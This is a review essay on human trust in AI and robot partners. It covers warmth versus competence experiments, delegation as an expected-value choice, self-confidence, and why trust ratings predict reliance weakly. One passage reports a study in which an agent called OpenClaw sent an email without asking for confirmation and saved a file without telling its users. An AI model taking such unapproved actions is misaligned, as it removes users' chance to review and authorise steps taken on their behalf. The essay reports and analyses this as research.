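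The explanation fits the second study less well. A matching coin there gave the other player 2 points, so a skilful prosocial partner was worth having. Even a selfish partner's coins gave the participant an average of 1 point each. Any coin she collected herself was worth 3 points, so a selfish partner would lower her score only if she could have reached more than a third of the coins it took. Yet competence lowered preference by almost as much as in the first study.

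People's preferences between particular agents partly fit the explanation. In the second study, participants preferred the error-prone selfish agent to the steady selfish one, and McKee and colleagues report no matching preference between the two prosocial agents. The study's statistical models estimate a single effect of competence for all partners, which could hide a harmful effect in selfish agents and a neutral or helpful one in prosocial agents. A model with an interaction between warmth and competence would test this directly.

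Lost points probably don't fully explain why people disliked skilful partners, however. When the researchers added the player's score to the model, competence still lowered preference in both studies. If lost points were the only reason, controlling for score should have removed most of that effect. Perhaps people also disliked being outplayed. One participant wrote of an agent, "Almost felt like he was taunting me." McKee and colleagues wonder whether their instructions made the game seem too competitive.

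In the third study, competence seems to have made no clear difference to whether an agent kept its partner. Competence is reported in the main text of the paper's earlier conference version as remaining a significant predictor alongside score, but the p-value in the appendix is 0.44.

### Skill and selfishness in a shared puzzle

Kulms and Kopp (2018), in *A Social Cognition Perspective on Human–Computer Trust*, give better evidence that the value of skill depends on intention, because they directly tested the two in combination. In their experiment, 80 German students played a game like Tetris with a computer agent. In each round, one player placed an easy block worth 5 points and the other placed a harder block worth 10. Both also earned a bonus if they completed enough rows together.

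The student suggested which block the agent should take. An unselfish agent accepted any suggestion, while a selfish one always insisted on the 10-point block. A competent agent put its blocks in the best place it could find. An incompetent one chose the worst place, which made the shared bonus impossible to win.

Afterwards, each student had four tokens to keep or give to the agent. A token doubled in value if given away, and the students believed that the agent faced the same decision. Kulms and Kopp measured trusting behaviour by the number of tokens given. They report averages on a scale from 1 to 5, which presumably stands for zero to four tokens, so the table shows each average minus 1.

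| | Competent agent | Incompetent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unselfish agent | 3.00 | 1.45 |
| Selfish agent | 1.50 | 1.10 |

People gave generously only when the agent was both competent and unselfish. Competence raised the amount they gave by 1.55 tokens when the agent was unselfish, but by only 0.40 when it was selfish. Selfishness made a large difference when the agent played well and no significant difference when it played badly.

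Skill became a disadvantage in Coins, but here the partner still gained from a selfish agent's skill, because the agent helped to win the bonus even though it took the better blocks.

Kulms and Kopp emphasise the importance of warmth, but competence had at least as large an average effect in their results. The agent's competence raised giving by 0.98 tokens overall and its unselfishness by 0.93. Competence also raised students' ratings of the agent's trustworthiness more, by 1.29 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.72 for unselfishness.

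The emphasis on warmth comes from a further analysis, in which warmth ratings accounted for the effect of unselfishness on giving, while competence ratings did not significantly predict giving. But competent play had also raised the warmth ratings, slightly more than unselfish play had. Someone who sees her partner ruin a puzzle may not be sure whether it is unable or unwilling to help. So some of the apparent influence of warmth may have come from the agent's skill.

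The tokens are also an odd measure of trust in a puzzle partner, because how well an agent places blocks doesn't show whether it will share its tokens. Students may have given more to the competent, unselfish agent out of gratitude for the bonus.

### Partners known only from a description

In both of these experiments, people watched their partner play. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) instead gave people a description of their partner. They assigned 400 Americans to play one round with either "an AI agent" or "a human". The description called the other player a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant, or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves, and rated the player's skill in the game as either 1 or 10 out of 10.

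The participant had ten tokens and could send any number of them to the other player, who received three times that number and could return as many as they liked. She would profit from sending tokens only if the other player returned more than she had sent.

| | AI agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Wants what is best for the participant | 6.32 tokens sent | 6.31 tokens sent |
| Wants what is best for themselves | 3.47 tokens sent | 4.85 tokens sent |

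The researchers had predicted that competence would matter more than warmth for AI partners, but goodwill mattered much more. Across all partners, a description with goodwill raised the amount sent from 4.16 to 6.31 tokens, while high skill raised it only from 4.89 to 5.56. Skill had the smaller effect even though people took in the statement about it, which changed their competence ratings by more than the statement about goodwill changed their warmth ratings.

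But participants had little reason to care about skill, because returning tokens takes no ability and their income depended entirely on the other player's willingness to share. The description of that willingness made the best choice nearly obvious, since a participant who fully believed that her partner wanted what was best for her should have sent all ten tokens. Each token was also worth only a penny.

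If skill is harmful in a selfish partner, people should have sent less to a highly skilled opponent than to an unskilled one. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no evidence that the effect of skill depended on goodwill (p = 0.80). This doesn't support the explanation for the Coins results, but the test is weak because it isn't clear what a skilled player of this game would do differently.

They suggest that people sent so little to self-interested AI agents out of fear of AI with goals of its own, but they didn't measure that fear. People might also have expected a self-interested human, but not a self-interested program, to feel some obligation to return part of the money.

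Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021), in *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, asked people to choose between AI systems. More people chose a system with high warmth than one with high competence, even when the warm system was plainly less competent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Technion study finds warmth of AI systems more important than capability*, the study had over 1,600 participants, and a warm system was one built for the consumer rather than the producer. The competent system used an advanced neural network, while the warm one might use an algorithm trained on less data.

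Warmth here concerns whose interests the system serves, so it is closer to goal alignment than to friendliness. People may well have chosen sensibly, since a very accurate system built for the producer could be very good at finding the product with the highest profit margin. Most people also find it hard to tell how differences in training data would affect results, whereas anyone can understand what it means for a system to work for somebody else.

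Two similar experiments with security robots varied the robot's stated social intent, meaning what people were told about its aims towards them. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) also varied the robot's reliability, and measured people's trust and their willingness to endorse using it. In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions instead of its reliability, and asked 340 people about their trust in the robot and their desire to use it.

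Endorsing a robot doesn't affect a person's pay, so these measures are weaker evidence about behaviour than a choice that does. A stated intention is also weaker evidence about a robot than its actions. If a company would describe its robot as benevolent whatever its software did, the description should not change anyone's beliefs.

### Failures of ability and failures of goodwill

A robot's failure can reduce trust by revealing a lack of ability or bad priorities. Researchers call the first kind of failure a performance violation and the second a moral violation. The two are hard to compare fairly because a robot that abandons an injured person on purpose usually does more damage than one that misreads a map.

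Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a search-and-rescue task in which the robot's moral and performance failures would be equally large. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) defines failures as equally large if they have the same effect on both the individual's score and the team's. If trust then falls by different amounts, the size of the loss in score can't be the reason.

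People could reasonably react differently to moral and performance violations even when the losses are equal. If a robot misses a victim because smoke blocks its camera, its partner should trust it less in smoke. If it leaves the victim behind to improve its own score, its partner should trust it less in any task where its score conflicts with the mission, even one that needs quite different skills. A moral violation should therefore damage trust more when such conflicts are common, and a performance violation should damage it more when the next task needs the skill that failed.

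The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) summarized experiments on human and robot teammates. It reported that robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners after some trust violations. It also reported that violations of ability had much stronger effects than violations of benevolence or integrity. The wording leaves it unclear whether ability failures reduced trust most in general or only widened the gap between robots and humans most.

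That second result conflicts with Langer and colleagues' study of hiring decisions, which Samson and Zaleskiewicz describe. In that study, a violation damaged trust in a human assistant more than in an automated one. People may hold machines to a higher standard in some jobs and humans in others, but the two results don't show which jobs.

### Shared and opposed interests

The table compares the experiments by what people gained or lost from their partner's skill. "Choice" means people chose a partner or gave up tokens, while "rating" includes preferences they only stated.

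| Experiment | What varied | Measure | What mattered more | Were interests shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues, first two studies | Selfishness and errors in play | Rating | Warmth, with competence a disadvantage | Partly |
| McKee and colleagues, third study | Selfishness and errors in play | Choice | Warmth | Partly |
| Kulms and Kopp | Selfishness and puzzle skill | Choice | About equal | Mostly |
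| Kulms and Kopp | Selfishness and puzzle skill | Rating | Competence | Mostly |
| Samson and Zaleskiewicz | Stated goodwill and skill | Choice | Goodwill | Depended on the other player's goodwill |
| Gilad and colleagues | Intended beneficiary and quality of the algorithm | Choice | Warmth | Depended on the system |
| AFRL | Type of trust violation | Rating | Ability | Mostly, as teammates |

Intention tends to matter more than ability where the partner could gain at the person's expense, and ability matters at least as much as intention where both want the same result. Two other studies, both cited by Samson and Zaleskiewicz, fit this pattern. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, people who solved chess puzzles in a team trusted highly competent teammates more, whether they were humans or AI agents. In the other, a meta-analysis of experiments with robots, competence had the greatest effect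 on trust. In most ordinary work with robots, people have little reason to suspect a conflict of interest, so they can concentrate on whether the robot works.

Still, this explanation comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Some participants watched their partner while others read a sentence about it, and the size of the differences in skill and goodwill also varied. In the first two Coins studies, for example, selfishness changed warmth ratings by over three times as much as errors changed competence ratings. A proper test would keep the same agents and task, and change only how far the two players' rewards conflict. If the explanation is right, a selfish partner's skill should go from helping the other player to harming them as their rewards conflict more.

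Such a test would also need to consider how well people could do without a partner. In the third Coins study, about 18 coins appeared in a typical round. With the new rewards, a player who collected all nine of her own coins while a prosocial partner collected its nine would earn 45 points. Alone, she would need to collect 15 coins to match that. A fast player might therefore expect to earn more by herself and turn down a partner she considered both warm and competent.

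## Self-confidence, cost and stakes in the decision to delegate

The fast Coins player who turns down a good partner is comparing what she would earn with that partner to what she would earn alone. Any decision to delegate involves a comparison like this, so it depends on a person's opinion of herself as well as of the machine. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) says that people can assign a task to an AI when they believe it will do the task more effectively or efficiently than they would. Efficiency matters because doing a task oneself takes time and effort, even for someone who does it better than the AI.

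### Comparing the two options

The simplest version of the comparison uses two expected values:

value of delegating = robot's chance of success × value of success

value of taking over = own chance of success × value of success − cost of taking over

Suppose a person thinks that the robot succeeds 60% of the time and that she succeeds 80%. She loses 3 points for taking over, and a failure earns nothing.

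| Value of success | Delegating | Taking over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5 | Delegate |
| 20 points | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 | Take over |

Her beliefs about the robot and her trust in it are the same in both rows. Her greater skill gains her 2 points on the smaller task and 4 on the larger one, but she loses 3 points by doing either task herself. Delegating and doing the task herself are equally good when success is worth 15 points. A researcher who knew only her trust rating would have to predict the same choice for both tasks and would get one of them wrong.

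Failures can also do damage. If failing the 10-point task loses 6 points instead of earning nothing, delegating is worth 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 points and taking over is worth 5 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.8, so she should take over. The stake is the difference in points between success and failure, which is 16 here.

So far, a success has been worth the same to her whoever achieves it, but that isn't true if the robot has different goals. Suppose its way of finishing the 10-point task is worth only 7 points to her, as when a car gets its passenger to work on time but leaves such small gaps in traffic that she arrives shaken. Delegating is now worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 points, so taking over is better, even though she still thinks the robot succeeds 60% of the time. A more capable robot could make up for this. If it never failed, delegating would be worth 7 points and she should let it carry on. But if its success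 were worth less to her than the 5 points she expects from taking over, she should take over even if it never failed.

The formula doesn't account for dislike of risk, and people seldom have such exact numbers in mind. It's still useful for checking which factors an experiment measured and which it left out. The drone game, for example, left out the participant's own skill at the task.

### Trust minus self-confidence

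Lee and Moray studied how operators responded to faults in a system that they could run manually or automatically. In 1992, they proposed that the more an operator's trust in the automatic controller exceeds her self-confidence in controlling the system by hand, the more likely she is to use the automation.

Lee and Moray's model resembles the formula without the stakes and the cost. In the example, the person's self-confidence exceeds her trust in the robot's ability by the same amount for both tasks, so their model would predict the same choice for both.

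Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested their account in three experiments and also asked whether people use automation more when a task is harder. Earlier research had found that they do when the automation is always on, but a few small or old studies had found no effect when people choose whether to switch it on.

In the first experiment, 155 undergraduates had to dispatch a truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching four-letter package codes. An alert signalled when to dispatch the truck and was right about 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it on for the next round. They made this choice once with easy codes and once with codes that looked alike.

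Students who never switched the alert on had much more self-confidence than trust. The gap was smaller among those who used it once, and smallest among those who used it both times. Self-confidence by itself also differed among all three groups, whereas trust differed only between the students who never used the alert and everyone else. As in the drone experiment, however, the students gave these ratings after making their choice, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

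The harder codes made no clear difference to how many students used the alert (60% and 55% in the two conditions, p = 0.26). Students dispatched 57% of trucks on time with the harder codes, compared with 63% with the easy ones. Their self-confidence hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that they were doing worse, and would then have had no new reason to ask for help.

Students who had first worked without the alert used it more often than those who had started with it. Patton had expected the opposite and suggests that working unaided first made the benefit of the alert more obvious. The gap between trust and self-confidence was about the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference in use.

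In the second experiment, 50 people recruited online had to work out which of several ships on a screen was hostile by moving their own ship and watching for another that chased it or copied its movements. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%, and the game had no penalty for using it. Unaided accuracy had practically no correlation with use of the aid (r = 0.007), even though people who did badly on their own had the most obvious reason to use it. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with use, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), although Patton counts it as support for her prediction.

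People used the aid 52% of the time with 5 ships and 63% of the time with 20 (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because Patton compared these two extremes after a test of all four difficulty levels found no significant difference (p = 0.13).

In the third experiment, Patton used the same task and tried to change how hard it seemed without changing how hard it was. About half of the 86 participants saw 2 ships before they faced 15, and the rest saw 28 first. Fifteen ships should have seemed harder after 2 than after 28, but both groups rated them about equally hard. Patton therefore couldn't test perceived difficulty as planned, but did find large differences between conditions with different numbers of ships.

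| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Perceived difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Use of the aid when people had a choice | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid had a correlation of 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence, −0.28 with self-confidence alone, and only 0.12 with trust alone. The low correlation with trust is consistent with the weak link between trust and use in Patton's review of earlier research. Trust minus self-confidence predicted use much better than trust alone, but only slightly better than self-confidence alone. It accounted for only about 10% of the variation in use.

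When Patton put all of her measures into one model, more ships and lower self-confidence each predicted more use of the aid. If a person had an even chance of switching it on, ten more ships would raise that chance to about 65%, and a one-point fall in self-confidence would raise it to about 61%. Trust, perceived workload and perceived difficulty had no significant effect in this model. The dissertation's abstract, however, reports that perceived workload influenced use.

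The number of ships may have an effect of its own because watching more ships by hand takes more effort, but the workload ratings should have reflected that effort. Another explanation is that people's ratings are imprecise and the count of ships is exact, so the count may capture some of the effect of self-confidence that the ratings miss.

None of the three experiments varied the value of a right answer or imposed a cost on working unaided, so they can't show how stakes or the cost of taking over affect the choice. The automation only gave advice, and participants still dispatched the trucks and identified the ships themselves, so the experiments are more about getting help with a task than handing it over.

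### Misjudging one's own ability

Suppose the person in the first example succeeds 65% of the time, not 80% as she believes. On the 20-point task, she takes over expecting 13 points but gets 10 on average. Delegating would have earned her an average of 12. On the 10-point task, her overconfidence doesn't affect her score, because she delegates anyway.

People seem to have only a rough idea of their own ability. In Patton's third experiment, self-confidence correlated at 0.34 with unaided performance, although the figure in the discussion of the results is 0.20.

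In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) studied people who could either classify each item themselves or pass it to an AI that was better than they were overall. Humans and the AI together could outperform the AI alone when the AI decided which items to pass to the humans, but not when the humans decided which items to pass to the AI.

A made-up example shows how a weaker partner can help. Out of 100 items, an AI gets 90% right on 80 easy ones and 40% right on 20 hard ones, for a total of 80. A person gets 60% right on both kinds. If the AI passes her the 20 hard items, she gets 12 right where it would have got 8, and the total rises to 84. If she delegates instead and keeps 20 items that are no harder for the AI than the rest, she gets 12 right and the AI gets about 64 of the other 80. The total is then about 76, which is worse than the AI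 alone, because she kept the wrong items.

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they couldn't judge their own capabilities correctly. They reject algorithm aversion as the explanation because participants tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy they were given. This misjudgment may be harder to fix than a reluctance to use AI, since people don't know they're making it.

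### Actions that a person can't take back

An AI agent is a system that can both answer questions and act on a user's behalf, for example by sending messages or changing files. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students all did the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how much they wanted the agent to ask for approval before acting.

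| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files are ready to submit | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

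Students wanted approval for the email much more than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with every other task except scheduling.

All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm, and 18 wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent did something the user wouldn't have authorised, even if the agent did it well. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a file during the scheduling task without telling them.

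The email is an awkward example of an unauthorised action because the task was to write and send it. One student admitted having told the agent to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may explain some of the drop in trust. The researchers inferred regret from ratings and written comments rather than measuring it directly, and they had prompted some of the comments by asking what was most confusing or risky about each task.

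A user can want to approve an agent's actions without distrusting it. Suppose an agent writes a good email 80% of the time. Sending a good email gains the user 10 points, and sending a bad one loses her 20. Letting the agent send everything unchecked is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points per email. If checking each email takes 1 point of effort and catches every bad one, delegating with checks is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. But if she could recall bad emails without losing any points, sending everything unchecked would be worth 8, so she would have no reason to check, even though her opinion of the agent's writing would be the same.

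Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone aren't enough. They point out that students were relaxed about the submission check, which had the highest stakes. The researchers classed that task as irreversible too, but the agent only picked out the right files and looked for missing ones. It didn't submit anything, so students could check its answer before acting on it. Their reaction suggests that people will let an agent work on something important if they keep the last step for themselves. It doesn't show how they would have felt if the agent had submitted the assignment. Irreversibility also raises the stakes itself, since a mistake in an email does more harm when nobody can recall it.

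As the researchers acknowledge, the study can't separate these features. The email task was the only one in which the agent did something irreversible, contacted another person and could have embarrassed the student, and it always came second. The study also had few students, all technically skilled and from one university. They may have been reacting to this version of OpenClaw, which sent emails without showing them to the students first, more than to AI agents in general.

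### Tasks that people want to keep

People can value doing a task for its own sake. If the person in the first example enjoys the 10-point task enough to add 2 points, doing it herself is worth 8 − 3 + 2 = 7 points, more than the 6 from delegating. She keeps the task, even though she trusts the robot as much as before.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Each person answered for nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life and work.

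On a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37 and workplace tasks 1.96. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, 1.51, and 32% of answers in that category were "none". Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues of 844 job tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of those tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary.

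Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation in the new survey. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, the amount of the task people wanted the AI to do rose by about 0.47 points. Among people with the same trust, those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Going from no worry to extreme worry would lower desired delegation by about 0.3 points, while going from the highest trust to the lowest would lower it by about 1.9. The wish to keep a fulfilling task is therefore partly separate from distrust, but on average it affects delegation much less. People who expected to save money wanted to delegate slightly more, and this effect was about as small as that of worry.

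The survey also asked people who wanted little or no automation why. They could answer that they enjoyed the task, that it felt too personal, that it needed empathy or that mistakes would be too serious. These answers would be more direct evidence of what people want to keep doing themselves, but Wheeler and colleagues don't report how often people chose each reason.

They also leave out the answers to their question closest to intention alignment, which asked whether the agent would serve its provider's business goals more than the user's needs. Their model doesn't include the question either, so some of the apparent effect of trust could come from beliefs about whose interests the agent serves.

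Stakes had no clear effect in the model. With the other factors accounted for, people wanted about the same amount of automation whether or not a task affected their long-term wellbeing or that of people they cared about. The formula can explain this, because higher stakes should make people more willing to delegate if they think the agent is more likely to succeed than they are, and less willing if they think the opposite. These effects could cancel out in an average. Testing this would require asking people how well they would do each task themselves. The survey measured their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, but not in themselves.

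All of these answers concern imagined agents, and the participants were unusually keen on AI, with 62% reporting a positive attitude to it. People who wanted at least some automation also described how the agent should work. In 48% of usable answers they asked it to do the task or take some action itself, in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, and in some they asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise people who wanted the final say, such as one who wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". People explicitly asked for this kind of control in only 9% of the answers. The OpenClaw students wanted it far more often, but they had just watched an agent send an email without asking, and the researchers had asked them directly about approval.

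## Why trust ratings predict behaviour poorly

A trust rating is a poor predictor of how much a particular person will rely on a machine, even if, on average, people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, as Lee and See wrote. Someone who trusts an agent to write a good email may give it a high trust rating and still insist on reading the email before it goes out.

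### How weak the link is

Patton reviewed experiments that measured trust with a questionnaire and also recorded how often people used an automated system or agreed with it. In ten papers, she found 25 correlations between trust and reliance across people. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust ratings account for only about 2% (0.15 squared) of the variation in reliance.

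The highest correlation came from 6 people. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 11% of the time. Another correlation in the same paper, also from 6 people, was −0.16.

The average is only approximate. Patton calls it a weighted average, but weighting the correlations in her table by sample size gives about 0.165, and she gives 0.13 in her discussion. The 25 correlations are also not all independent, because some come from the same sample. For example, one group of 100 people supplied one correlation for acting on alarms and another for accepting that all was well when no alarm sounded. One paper, by Chien and colleagues, accounts for half of the total weight, and the weighted average without it is 0.10.

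Many other studies measured both trust and reliance but didn't publish the figures Patton needed. One paper reported a significant correlation and left out a non-significant one, which may have raised the average slightly. The link between trust and reliance is weak by any of these averages.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the journal version, also covers experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of the automation. For instance, an improvement that raised trust by 20 points out of 100 would raise use by only about 10 percentage points.

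In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people relied on a system more as it improved and less as it got worse, but their trust ratings didn't change. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's advice, which may have affected how they judged the advice.

Trust may be more closely related to how much people watch a machine. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, measured by eye movements, so people who trusted a machine more tended to watch it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But this average comes from three correlations in two papers, with about 41 people in total.

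### Comparing people and following one person

Trust ratings can correlate weakly with behaviour across people even when the two correlate strongly within each person. In this made-up example, two passengers rate their trust in the same car from 0 to 100 on two kinds of road.

| | Trust on motorways | Use on motorways | Trust in snow | Use in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passenger | 80 | 50% | 60 | 30% |
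| Second passenger | 50 | 70% | 30 | 50% |

Suppose two passengers each use a self-driving car more in situations where they trust it more. The first passenger trusts the car more overall but uses it less, perhaps because she enjoys driving. A researcher who compared only their averages would conclude that trust reduces use.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 engineering students to judge answers about seven short videos. The students believed that an AI had produced every answer. After each one, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said what they would do with a similar video: reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

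When a student's trust was one point above her own average, her odds of choosing to delegate more were 15 times as high. That would turn an even chance into about 94%. A student whose average trust was one point higher than another's also had about 80 times the odds of delegating more. So this study doesn't support the idea that trust matters only when it changes within a person.

These odds ratios look so large partly because the statistical model allows for very large differences between students in their general willingness to delegate. The simple rank correlation across all 392 trials was 0.52. That is still far above Patton's average, but Patton's review counted what people actually did, whereas these students only said what they would do, moments after rating their trust and with nothing depending on the answer.

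Even so, students chose to keep some control in 79% of the 217 trials in which they rated their trust highly (3 or 4). Of the 48 times they chose full delegation, 45 followed a rating of 3 or 4. High trust was therefore close to a requirement for full delegation, but it usually wasn't enough. Students also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust didn't show a similar trend.

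*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study on AI financial advice, also reports a fairly strong link between changes in a person's trust and changes in their reliance (standardised coefficient 0.53).

### How averaging makes the link look stronger

Some studies report much higher correlations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 between people's trust in an AI assistant and how often they switched to its answer. But it grouped the choices by trust rating and correlated the ratings with each group's average, which removes most of the differences between individual choices.

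Suppose that ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common, and that the chance of accepting advice rises steadily from 40% at a rating of 1 to 60% at a rating of 5. The acceptance rates for the five ratings lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the ratings is 1. The correlation between individual ratings and individual choices is only 0.14, because 40% of the least trusting people accept the advice and 40% of the most trusting reject it. Knowing a person's rating therefore barely helps to predict their choice, even though average acceptance rises steadily with trust.

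The same issue affects *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023). For each photograph of a face, 100 participants either identified the emotion themselves or left it to a partner, which was an AI, a robot or a person. The partner first announced how long it would take, from 1 to 20 seconds. Longer waits strongly reduced both trust in the partner and use of it, with standardised effects of −0.73 and −0.72.

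The researchers calculated these effects from averages over groups of about 15 people. In a second experiment, 17 students sat with a real robot, and each average covered only about four people. The effects shrank to −0.26 for trust and −0.39 for use. The physical robot may have made people more patient, but the effects probably shrank partly because smaller groups average out less of the variation between people.

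### One rating for several tasks

An overall trust rating covers many tasks, but each decision to delegate concerns only one. Soh and colleagues found that general trust is a much poorer guide when people haven't seen the machine do that type of task.

An experiment with pilots shows how much a single trust rating can miss. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators do four jobs at once in a simulator. They could hand any job to automation at any time, and they completed one trust questionnaire after each of four trials. The table shows how often they handed over each job without a prompt from the system.

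| Job | Trials in which aviators delegated it |
|---|---|
| Managing resources | 87% |
| Tracking a target | 75% |
| Communications | 37% |
| Monitoring systems | 35% |

An aviator's single trust rating for a trial can't explain why she delegated two of the four jobs and kept the rest. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people delegated resource management and tracking more often because they demand continuous attention.

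Trust also didn't predict how long the aviators left the automation on. This was true of both the questionnaire and an earlier measure of their general willingness to trust automation, although the two measures predicted each other. The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate, even though more use was associated with better scores.

This is weak evidence that trust has no effect, because the study was small. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a link several times as strong as Patton's average.

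A fault in one part of a system can also change people's trust ratings for other parts without a matching change in behaviour. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested a simulated smart home in which four components either shared one voice or each had their own. When one component became less reliable, people who heard a single voice changed their trust ratings for all the components, while people who heard four voices lowered their trust only in that component. But the number of voices had no effect on how people used the system.

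### Ratings and choices at different moments

Patton accepted trust questionnaires from any point in an experiment. A rating given after a failure, as some were in the drone experiment, may accurately reflect the person's trust at that moment but be a poor guide to their earlier choices.

Maehigashi and Yamada measured trust both during and after a task. Participants rated their partner repeatedly, then filled in part of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire by Ullman and Malle that asks how well words such as "dependable" and "skilled" describe a machine. For people with a robot partner, average trust during the task had a correlation of 0.40 with the questionnaire score. The correlation was −0.11 for people with an AI partner and −0.16 for people with a human partner, and neither was significant.

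Timing may not be the only reason the two measures gave different results, since the repeated question was directly about trust and the questionnaire was about reliability and competence. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that people remembered a few very long waits and gave lower final scores because of them. With only about 30 people per partner, the difference between robots and the other partners could also be due to chance. But a researcher who used only one of these measures might have reached quite different conclusions about who trusted the partner, depending on which one they chose.

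### How people use the scale

Two people who both expect a car to succeed 80% of the time might rate their trust in it at 5 and 7 out of 7. If they then use the car equally often, the difference in their ratings doesn't correspond to any difference in behaviour. People's ratings and choices also vary from day to day for no particular reason.

Statisticians have a formula for how much random variation of this kind weakens a correlation:

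observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of rating × consistency of behaviour)

Consistency runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a measure with no random error. If the rating has a consistency of 0.8 and the behaviour 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will be measured as about 0.32. It would shrink to 0.15 if both measures had a consistency of only 0.3. Random error therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

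The formula doesn't cover a lasting habit of choosing high or low numbers, because someone who always uses 7 to mean what other people mean by 5 is perfectly consistent. This habit weakens the link between ratings and behaviour, but it can strengthen the link between two ratings by pushing both in the same direction. That may be one reason Chiatti and colleagues found such a strong link between trust and stated plans.

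Trust questionnaires that researchers have tested only against people's intentions also call for caution. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues that responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted how much people intended to rely on it. A scale could pass both tests and still predict people's actual choices poorly.

### Choices that leave little room for trust

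People can rely on a machine they don't trust when they have no good alternative. According to Patton, the researchers Hoff and Bashir proposed that trust has less influence on reliance when people have less freedom to decide or can't tell how much the machine is helping. Low self-confidence and a heavy workload can have a similar effect.

In an extreme case, everybody makes the same choice. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building and then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

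No trust rating could have predicted who would follow the robot in the main experiment, because nobody refused. The paper's title calls this overtrust, but people may have had other reasons to follow. They had little time to think, and they might have assumed that a robot in a university building during a fire was there to help with evacuation. They might also have doubted that researchers would let them get hurt. The experiment shows that seeing the robot fail didn't stop people from relying on it, but not how much they trusted it.

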